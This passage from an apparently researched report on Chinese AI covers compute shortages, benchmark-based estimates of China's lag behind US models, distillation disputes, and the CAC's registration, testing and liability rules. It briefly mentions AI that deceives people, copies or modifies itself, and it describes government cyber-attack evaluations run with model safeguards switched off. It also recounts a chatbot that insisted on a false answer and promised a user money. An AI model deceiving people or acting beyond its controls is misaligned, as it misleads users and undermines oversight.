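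For the companies, the shortage is the better explanation. DeepSeek's two funding rounds brought in about $23 billion, and Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. If money were all it needed, DeepSeek could pay for more than 40 such runs. The United States also seems to lead China by more in computing than in spending. Heffernan cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute, compared with 7.5 times as much capital spending. The two figures measure different things, but the difference is consistent with Chinese companies getting less computing for their money.

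Capital still matters for weaker companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax, which cannot count on investors to cover their losses forever. A shortage of chips does not prove that a company wants them for AGI, since cloud customers need chips too. DeepSeek will be a better test because Liang told investors that it plans to build large clusters of its own. If it gets the chips and still trains models the size of V4-Pro, a lack of computing power will no longer be a good explanation for not training larger ones.

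The shortage explains much less about the government. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing could have quickly eased the shortage at its frontier laboratories, but it chose to protect domestic chipmakers. It may have had good reasons, since the United States could cut off the supply again at any time. A government racing to reach AGI first, and expecting the race to end within a few years, would more likely have taken the chips, while one that hoped for AGI in the 2040s might well accept slower progress now in exchange for its own chip industry.

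## How close Chinese models are to the frontier

China's best models are much closer to the American frontier than its share of the world's chips would suggest. Most estimates made in 2026 put them between four and eight months behind. These estimates differ partly because some tests are harder than others, and partly because there are several ways to convert test scores into a lag in months.

### Turning scores into months

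The basic way to measure the gap between American and Chinese models is to count the months between the dates when each first reached a given score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. The lag shows that GLM-5.2 matched the leading model of March, but Z.ai could need more than 3.4 months to reach 60.

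Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the lag: compare the Chinese model with an American one just above it, compare it with one just below it, or fit a smooth line through each country's results. The choice can change the estimate by months. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was five months behind if matched with Gemini 3 Pro, and more than eight if matched with GPT-5.

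Epoch AI (2026) estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, its researchers took the highest-scoring open model and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted the open model as having caught up with the older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of these recalculations.

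This rule decides uncertain cases in open models' favor. When the researchers required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The size of the gap suggests a lag of about seven months, since open models were on average 8 points behind and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

### Open models and Chinese models

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, counting both open and closed models. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Many people use the lag of open models as a stand-in for China's, but some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

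A likely reason this figure is higher than four months is that the longer average includes 2023 and 2024, when Chinese companies were further behind and Meta's Llama models were among the best open ones. Closed Chinese models probably don't explain the difference. In April 2026 Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on the index, slightly below the open Kimi K2.6, released the same day.

Epoch AI warns that its four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares two separate sets of benchmarks and finds that public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private tests could exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret may run Chinese models through outside hosting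 companies, and a badly configured copy will score lower than the original.

### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it set up itself. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was working properly. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

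CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's points scale for ability, V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. These scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro's closest match among earlier leading models was GPT-5, from August 2025.

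Some of the individual results show where the gap comes from.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
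| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

All three models answer nearly all the science and mathematics questions correctly, so those tests barely separate them. V4 Pro falls well behind on the two tests whose questions are private. It also falls behind on the hacking challenges, which are public, so secrecy doesn't fully explain the gap. Those challenges are harder and require a model to work through many steps with software tools.

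On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, by contrast, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek obviously wants its model to look good. CAISI may be biased too, since it works for a government competing with China, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, as CAISI explained in an earlier report on DeepSeek. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. Its figure is the more reliable of the two, although a different mix of tests could easily move it by a month or two.

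Z.ai narrowed the gap with the frontier in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability, and with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but it scored 42% on CAISI's private programming test, well below even Opus 4.6.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached similar figures on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. A second test puts a model inside a simulated company network and counts how many of the 32 steps of an attack it completes. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. GLM-5.2 did as well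 on this test as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even at its release.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models had gained ground. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. The lag can look short just after the leading models improve sharply, and it then grows every month until the models behind them make the same improvement. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not optimize its setup for them.

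### Kimi K3 and what followed

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) sums up how many people reacted. The article relies on rankings by Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. Kimi K3 ranked above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), and above Claude Opus 4.8 in the broader ranking for text.

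K3 also did very well on other tests. It came second on a private test of office work with thousands of input files, scoring 1543 points to Fable 5's 1574 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026). On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored 13 points more than Kimi K2.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and about the same as GPT-5.5, which was less than three months older. The scores in June and July, on what appears to be the same version of the index (4.1), were 60 for Fable 5, 57 for Kimi K3, 51 for GLM-5.2 and 44 for Kimi K2.6.

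Kimi K3 compared less well with American models on hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in the simulated company network K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished it in six and seven. In a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The testers ran only a few evaluations, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

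K3 appears to have caught up in front-end coding but to be far behind in hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put it at least four months behind overall and probably six, and argued that each month of lag now represents more progress than before. His assessment seems fairer than the Axios headline, though it is one person's judgement from the first days after release.

Results from the autumn are even less consistent. On 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on the LiveBench test, down from about 15% earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. These percentages don't show how many months behind the Chinese models are. If the leaders' scores rise by only two points in six months, a two-point gap still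 represents six months of progress. V4.1 Flash also ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

Eleven days later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months in checking photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

In July, Kimi K3 was 3 points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. By late November the gap looked much wider, at 18 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. However, Artificial Analysis had changed its method since July. K3.1 Pro scored 10 points less than K3 had, and Moonshot is unlikely to have made its model that much worse. The new version of the index includes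 a measure of hallucination, a weakness of K3, which had a hallucination rate of 51%. Some of the wider gap comes from the new method and some from stronger American models, but the two totals aren't enough to work out how much is due to each.

Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag may grow to nine months if Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. Nobody has yet measured a general lag that long for the newest models.

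### What Chinese researchers think

Some developers of these models are more cautious than the American press. On 10 January 2026 Tsinghua University and Z.ai held a meeting in Beijing called AGI-Next, where the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates the answers.

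Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20%, and called that "already very optimistic". He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and said American companies put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models. At Alibaba, meeting customers' needs already used most of its computing power.

Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening" because most of the American ones are closed. He said Chinese companies felt good about releasing open models but had not caught up as much as they imagined. His company had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange two days earlier, so he had good reason to sound more confident, which makes his warning more credible.

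Tang's point also shows that every figure in this section is limited, because testers can only compare the models they can access. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, may hold models back too. But a laboratory with much more computing power can probably keep more in reserve, so the measured gap is more likely to understate the true gap than to overstate it.

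Yao Shunyu of Tencent was the most hopeful and called the probability "quite high". He argued that once someone has shown that a thing can be done, Chinese teams reproduce it quickly and often improve on it, as happened in manufacturing and electric cars. He said China would need better chipmaking equipment, business customers who will pay for good software, and more people willing to take big risks. He thought the last mattered most, because Chinese researchers still preferred problems that others had shown to be solvable.

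Yao's optimism has limits, since he chose OpenAI when the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead the next major change in AI methods. His view makes sense if China can win by improving on other people's discoveries. That has worked in industries where the leaders slowed down, but the frontier in AI is still advancing quickly. Lin's estimate seems better supported because he gave specific reasons why Chinese laboratories have trouble doing the research that would put them ahead.

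### Distillation

Some Americans think Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier partly by copying, using a method called distillation. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A developer sends the teacher many questions or tasks, saves its answers, including its written reasoning if that is visible, and trains the student to give similar answers. This is far cheaper than having experts write the examples, and the developer doesn't need the teacher's weights. Developers often distill their own models, for instance to make a small, cheap version of a large one. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

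In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation. Test scores can't resolve the dispute. The best evidence would be the American companies' records of who sent which questions to their models, but independent researchers can't normally inspect those records.

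The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests in the public versions of their models, so a company that copied those versions would get plenty of good website code but few working attacks. AISI and CAISI switched off these blocks when they tested the American models, so they measured skills that a distiller could not easily have copied.

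GLM-5.2 does not fit this pattern. CAISI found it closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, whereas a model that relied heavily on distillation should be further behind in hacking. Z.ai may have distilled less than Moonshot, or it may have trained GLM-5.2 more on hacking and programming. Alternatively, Moonshot may have focused less on hacking for reasons unrelated to distillation.

Even if the accusation is true, it would not mean that Moonshot cannot build models itself. A company that distills another model still needs a strong base model, and the other model's answers do not show how to train one with trillions of parameters. At AGI-Next, Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin described how his team had doubled the amount its models learn from each token and fixed the instability that had threatened the training of Kimi K2. Distillation helps most with the later stage of training, when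 a model learns to reason, write code and use tools. That matches thezvi's impression that K3 was "somewhat distilled" and closer to the frontier in this stage than in the earlier one.

Distillation would, however, make a short lag weaker evidence that a company could lead. A distilled model can overtake the model it learned from with enough training of its own, but a company that depends on copying has nobody to copy once it is in front. Its lag would also depend partly on how well American companies guard their models. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was having to deal with such obstacles, according to Tom's Hardware. If Chinese models now fall further behind, distillation will look more important, but it will be hard to tell whether these defences or the tighter American rules on renting chips abroad, introduced at almost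 the same time, were responsible.

### Capability and intent

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian criticises Americans for mistaking China's ambitions for achievements. People can also make the opposite mistake of treating an achievement, such as a model four months behind the frontier, as proof of an ambition to build AGI.

A near-frontier model shows that a company has the talent and engineering skill to attempt AGI, but a company would also build one to sell software. Yao said at AGI-Next that most consumers no longer notice when a chatbot gets cleverer, but that businesses will pay much more for the best model because they cannot predict which tasks a weaker one will fail at, so someone has to check its work.

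An organisation can also pursue AGI without scoring near the frontier on these tests. BIGAI, for example, is developing a "digital child" instead of training a very large language model.

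## Registration, testing and liability before public release

A Chinese company that has trained a chatbot has to register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before releasing it to the public. Registration involves testing the model, submitting a file of safety documents and letting officials try it themselves. Most of the company's obligations come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government agencies issued in July 2023.

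### What the Interim Measures require

Article 2 limits the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 22 includes services offered through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt, so the Hangzhou company could use its model internally without registering anything. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 allows the CAC to have other agencies block it.

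Article 4 requires providers to uphold the core socialist values, the Party's official list of values. It prohibits "fake and harmful information" and content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and take effective steps to make answers more accurate.

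A company planning a public launch has to consider the Measures long before its model is finished, because they also cover training. Article 7 requires the company to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect others' intellectual property, and get consent to use personal information unless the law provides another basis. It must also work to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of its data. Article 8 requires it to give data labelers clear rules and check samples of their work.

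Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to register, which involves a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The Measures do not define those phrases, but officials apply them to ordinary chatbots and image generators, so the Hangzhou app would qualify.

The Measures are also partly industrial policy. Article 6 encourages companies to share computing resources and calls for public platforms for training data. Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation that gives development and security equal weight.

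### From finished model to launch

The best description of the procedure is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers had guided AI companies through the process, which had two parts. The first was an algorithm filing from 2022 rules on recommendation systems and was largely a formality. The second was a much more demanding registration for large models, which regulators had introduced without an official name.

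For the Hangzhou company, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. It files basic information about itself, its algorithm and its training data.
2. It tests the model and writes a security self-assessment. It sends this to the cyberspace office of its province, together with its user agreement, its rules for data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It creates test accounts so that officials, or possibly outside agencies working for them, can question the model.
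4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
5. The central CAC reviews the application. After acceptance, the company can launch the app, and must display the model's name and registration number.

It is unclear how provincial offices and the central CAC divide the testing. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices tested models themselves, while others said the offices only forwarded documents to Beijing. Practice may vary by province. The CAC had not published what it tests, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the main concern was the content of the models' answers.

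Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, estimates that the algorithm filing takes two to five months or more and that full registration then takes another three to six. It does not explain how it reached these figures, and the two procedures may overlap. The range is plausible because officials can send the model back repeatedly.

Researchers disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argued that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. A company cannot formally fail, but it can remain stuck in testing, which prevents its launch just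 as a refusal would.

Nobody outside the CAC knows how often this happens, since the agency publishes only successful registrations. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36kr counted 305 models in China and estimated that about 45% had registered. The other 55% is not a failure rate, because 60 of the 305 models came from academic institutions, which may never have wanted to launch a public service.

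The procedure may have become easier since then. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering reserving the full process for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to make registration simpler and cheaper. The CAC has since accepted applications much faster, but the reason could be simpler checks, more staff or better-prepared companies.

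Companies probably do not repeat the whole process each time they improve a model. Chinese companies update their models every few months, but in September and October 2026 the CAC recorded 133 new registrations and only one change to an existing registration. Some updates may count as new services, while others may only need the company's own safety assessment.

### What the company has to test

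The Interim Measures prohibit illegal content but don't explain how to test for it. That task fell to TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) required companies to carry out a safety assessment and submit the results when they registered. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is published in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

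The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But it was designed to support registration, so a company that ignored it would struggle to convince the CAC that its model was safe. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Because so many developers were involved, the standard probably sets thresholds that leading companies can meet.

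Both versions use a list of 31 risks, in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, separatism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, region, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
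| Falling short in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers about medicine or finance |

The list does not mention a model that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. TC260-003 did tell companies, in its general provisions, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test or pass mark for these risks, and the requirements in the 2025 standard do not repeat the passage. The testing therefore has little to do with the risks people usually associate with AGI.

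The first numerical limit applies to training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", mainly meaning content that contains any of the first 29 risks, the company cannot collect from that source. If the source is within the limit, the company can collect from it, but must check the data again after collection and filter out prohibited material before use.

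All the remaining data must then be filtered. The standard suggests that people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, after filtering and find at least 96% of them clean. Software should check at least a tenth of the data and find at least 98% of it clean. These limits allow some prohibited material in the training data, which is sensible because nobody could read trillions of words.

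Companies may use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the standard does not specify a percentage. TC260-003 also banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 requirements do not include that ban, although the 5% limit would still exclude many political websites.

The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering data and checking what users type. The list should have at least 200 keywords for each risk involving core socialist values and at least 100 for each type of discrimination. These minimums add up to only 2,500 keywords, so the company has a lot of freedom in choosing the rest. It should update the list at least once a week.

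Its main bank of test questions should contain at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse to answer, and a third has at least 500 that it must answer. The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. The company should update the banks at least once a month.

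### Passing the test

If the Hangzhou company uses the smallest samples in the standard, it needs the following results.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% | At least 900 safe answers |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | At least 285 refusals |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | At most 15 refusals |

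To pass both of the last two tests, a model has to tell acceptable questions about Chinese history from unacceptable ones. A chatbot that refused every question about politics would do well on the first of the two, but would probably refuse far more than 15 of the questions it must answer. One that answered everything would pass the second test but fail the first.

The test has only 300 questions, so chance slightly affects the result. A model that refuses exactly 95% of the questions it should refuse in the long run would pass slightly more than half the time. One that refuses 97% would almost always pass, and one that refuses 93% would still pass about one time in ten. A company could therefore get a slightly substandard model through by testing it repeatedly, though officials can also ask their own questions.

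The 90% test applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so the company cannot pass by placing a keyword filter between an unsafe model and its users. It has to change the model itself, for instance by training it on examples of acceptable answers.

The 5% limit on each data source and the 90% pass mark are in the main requirements of the 2025 standard, while the refusal rates and the sizes of the keyword list and question banks are in an appendix marked "for reference". TC260-003 had put the keyword list and question banks in its main text, so on paper the newer standard is more flexible about method. This may make little difference in practice, since companies still have to satisfy officials and following the appendix is the obvious way to do so. CSET, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies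 compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### Building on a registered model

A second company that wants to add the Hangzhou model to its travel app can use a shorter procedure, called dengji (登记), at its local CAC office if it only calls the model through an API. English sources usually call this procedure "registration" and the full process "filing". Tech Jacks Solutions says registration takes two to three months and requires simpler documents, which rely on the original model's filing.

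The registration the second company needs depends on how it uses the model. AppInChina, a firm that handles these applications, explains in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that the full process applies to models that a company has developed, fine-tuned or deployed independently. If the travel company downloaded an open model's weights and ran them on its own servers, it would need full registration, even if the model's developer had already registered its own chatbot. This makes sense from the regulator's point of view, because anyone with the weights can undo the safety training.

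AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* says that a public AI function may require registration even when it is a minor part of a larger app. Tools for a company's own employees generally don't require it. For services sold only to other businesses, it can depend on the product and the local office. AppInChina earns money from applications, so it has a reason to describe the requirement broadly, but Bit Wise also heard that officials sometimes applied it to products meant only for businesses.

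### Who is responsible for the answers

Registration does not protect the Hangzhou company if its chatbot later produces something illegal. Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes providers responsible as "producers" of online content, so the company is responsible for its chatbot's answers much as a publisher is for its articles, even though a user's question prompted them. It is responsible for every unsafe answer after launch, even though the 90% pass mark might allow 100 in a test of 1,000.

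Article 14 requires the company, when it discovers illegal content, to stop generating and spreading it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. If a user uses the chatbot for illegal activities, the company must take measures such as warning the user, limiting functions or suspending the service. It must also keep records and report the user. Article 15 requires a simple way for the public to complain, with deadlines for a response.

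Under Article 19, inspectors can ask the company to explain where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how its algorithm works. The regulator's access therefore continues after launch. Bit Wise found that companies and the CAC stayed in contact about models already online, as they do about other internet platforms.

The Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers to penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which could cost a company that depends on its app more than a fine would. The police and the criminal courts can deal with more serious offences.

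Regulators act on a large scale. In the first phase of a CAC campaign against misuse of AI, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The number of products is more than seven times the combined total on the CAC's two lists at the end of August 2026, so either many services operate without registration or the CAC also counted much smaller things, such as individual chatbot characters.

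### What courts have decided

Chinese courts have had to decide how much AI providers owe people harmed by their systems. Two early cases concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In one, a website let users generate pictures through another company's model, and users who asked for Ultraman got pictures very similar to the original character. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that the website had infringed copyright, awarded the Chinese licence holder 10,000 yuan, and ordered the website to stop ordinary prompts from producing such images.

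The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the website had not trained the model. But it criticised the website for having no complaints channel, no warning to users about infringement and no labels on its images. The ruling suggests that a company using someone else's model must still control what its own service produces.

In the second case, the Hangzhou Internet Court considered a platform where users could upload pictures and train small add-on models to reproduce a character. The court held that the platform had helped its users infringe the copyright, though it had not infringed it directly. The court reasoned that the platform should have noticed such a famous character and could have taken steps to prevent the infringement. The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the decision in December 2024.

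A later Hangzhou case set a limit on liability for mistakes. A chatbot gave a user false information about a university. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. In a ruling publicised in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim. The court reasoned that a chatbot is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company.

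The court also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product. Under China's Civil Code, the maker of a defective product can be liable without fault, but the user of a service normally has to prove fault. The company had warned users that answers might be wrong and had used common methods to improve accuracy. The user had not proved that the false answer caused him any loss.

However, the court distinguished ordinary mistakes from content that the law prohibits, which it expected developers to control much more strictly. A Chinese developer that has taken reasonable care therefore faces little legal risk if its chatbot gives wrong information about a university's campus, but it cannot rely on the same defence if the chatbot gives a prohibited political answer.

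These cases are useful guides, but other courts do not have to follow them, and the sums were tiny. The government may soon adopt a similar approach to liability. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) describes a draft that the National Data Administration published in November 2026. Under the draft, an AI company that has followed the law and taken reasonable measures could cite this to reduce or avoid liability, while a company that has not would be liable for the harm it causes. If the final version keeps this wording, safety test records would become valuable evidence in court as well as part of the registration file.

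### How many services have registered

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed full registration and 955 apps or functions the local procedure, according to the latest official figures in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Earlier totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026).

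| Date | Full registration | Local procedure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In 2025, 446 services completed full registration and 330 apps used the local route. In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed full registration and 520 apps used the local route. More companies seem to be building on existing models, which fits the government's aim of spreading AI through the economy.

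ABC Color points out that the totals are not counts of Chinese models or AI companies. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were on the list by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), but most entries are much less well known. Foreign companies can also appear. A headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple had completed registration to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops, so a registration can cover particular devices as well as a model.

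### New rules in 2025 and 2026

If the Hangzhou company launches its app at the end of 2026, it must meet more requirements than it would have in 2023. Since 1 September 2025, separate rules have required providers to label AI-generated content. Some labels must be visible or audible to users, while others are hidden in a file's metadata so that online platforms can detect them. The Interim Measures already required labels on content such as images and video, but the newer rules are more detailed and also cover text.

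The revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*, it includes provisions on AI and coordinates better with China's laws on data and personal information. The law supports AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for stronger safety supervision. The maximum fine for the most serious violations rose to 10 million yuan, which a small start-up would struggle to pay but would be a minor expense for Tencent or Alibaba.

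Chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners are also subject to the interim measures on human-like interactive services, which took effect in July 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over when a user talked about suicide. These rules address emotional dependence, which the 31 risks cover only indirectly, as harm to health. In September and October, one human-like service completed registration.

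China's new standards for AI agents deal more with technical compatibility than with safety. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry newsletter, reports that China published seven guidance standards in July 2026 on how agents from different companies can work together. They cover digital identities, descriptions of what an agent can do, and how agents find one another and use software tools. An identity system could help officials trace a harmful action to its source, but companies don't have to adopt the standards because they are only guidance.

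When a phone assistant runs on the device, the company cannot filter every answer on its own servers. The 2025 standard therefore requires a security module on the phone, with a keyword list that updates when the phone goes online. Companies have started registering such assistants, and etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) names products from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun.

### A general AI law

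China has regulated AI mainly by type of service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, traces this approach from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to human-like services in 2026 and describes the system as largely complete. Officials have been promising a general law for much of 2026, so they apparently still see gaps.

China still had no national law devoted to AI in November, according to Caixin. In March the National People's Congress planned only to strengthen its research on AI legislation, etnet reported. In May the State Council promised to accelerate a comprehensive law, but none of the 14 draft laws it intended to submit to the legislature that year was about AI, according to the list translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning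 agency, again promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" law.

Local governments are moving sooner. Hangzhou and Xiamen published draft regulations to promote their AI industries in July, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state magazine Liaowang (瞭望), presents local AI laws as trials that could prepare for national safety rules. At the November press conference, the planning official also promised safety standards covering AI's whole "life cycle". If these standards applied to training and internal use, a company could face safety requirements even for a model it never planned to release publicly.

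## How political rules change what models say

Chinese developers control what their models say about politics at several stages, from the choice of training data to live chats with users. Some controls are part of the model and remain when someone abroad downloads the weights. Others are separate software that runs only in the company's app or API. The same model can therefore look heavily censored in one study and only mildly censored in another.

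### The layers of control

| Layer | What the company does | Does it come with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves out prohibited sources and passages | Yes, as gaps and slant in what the model has learned |
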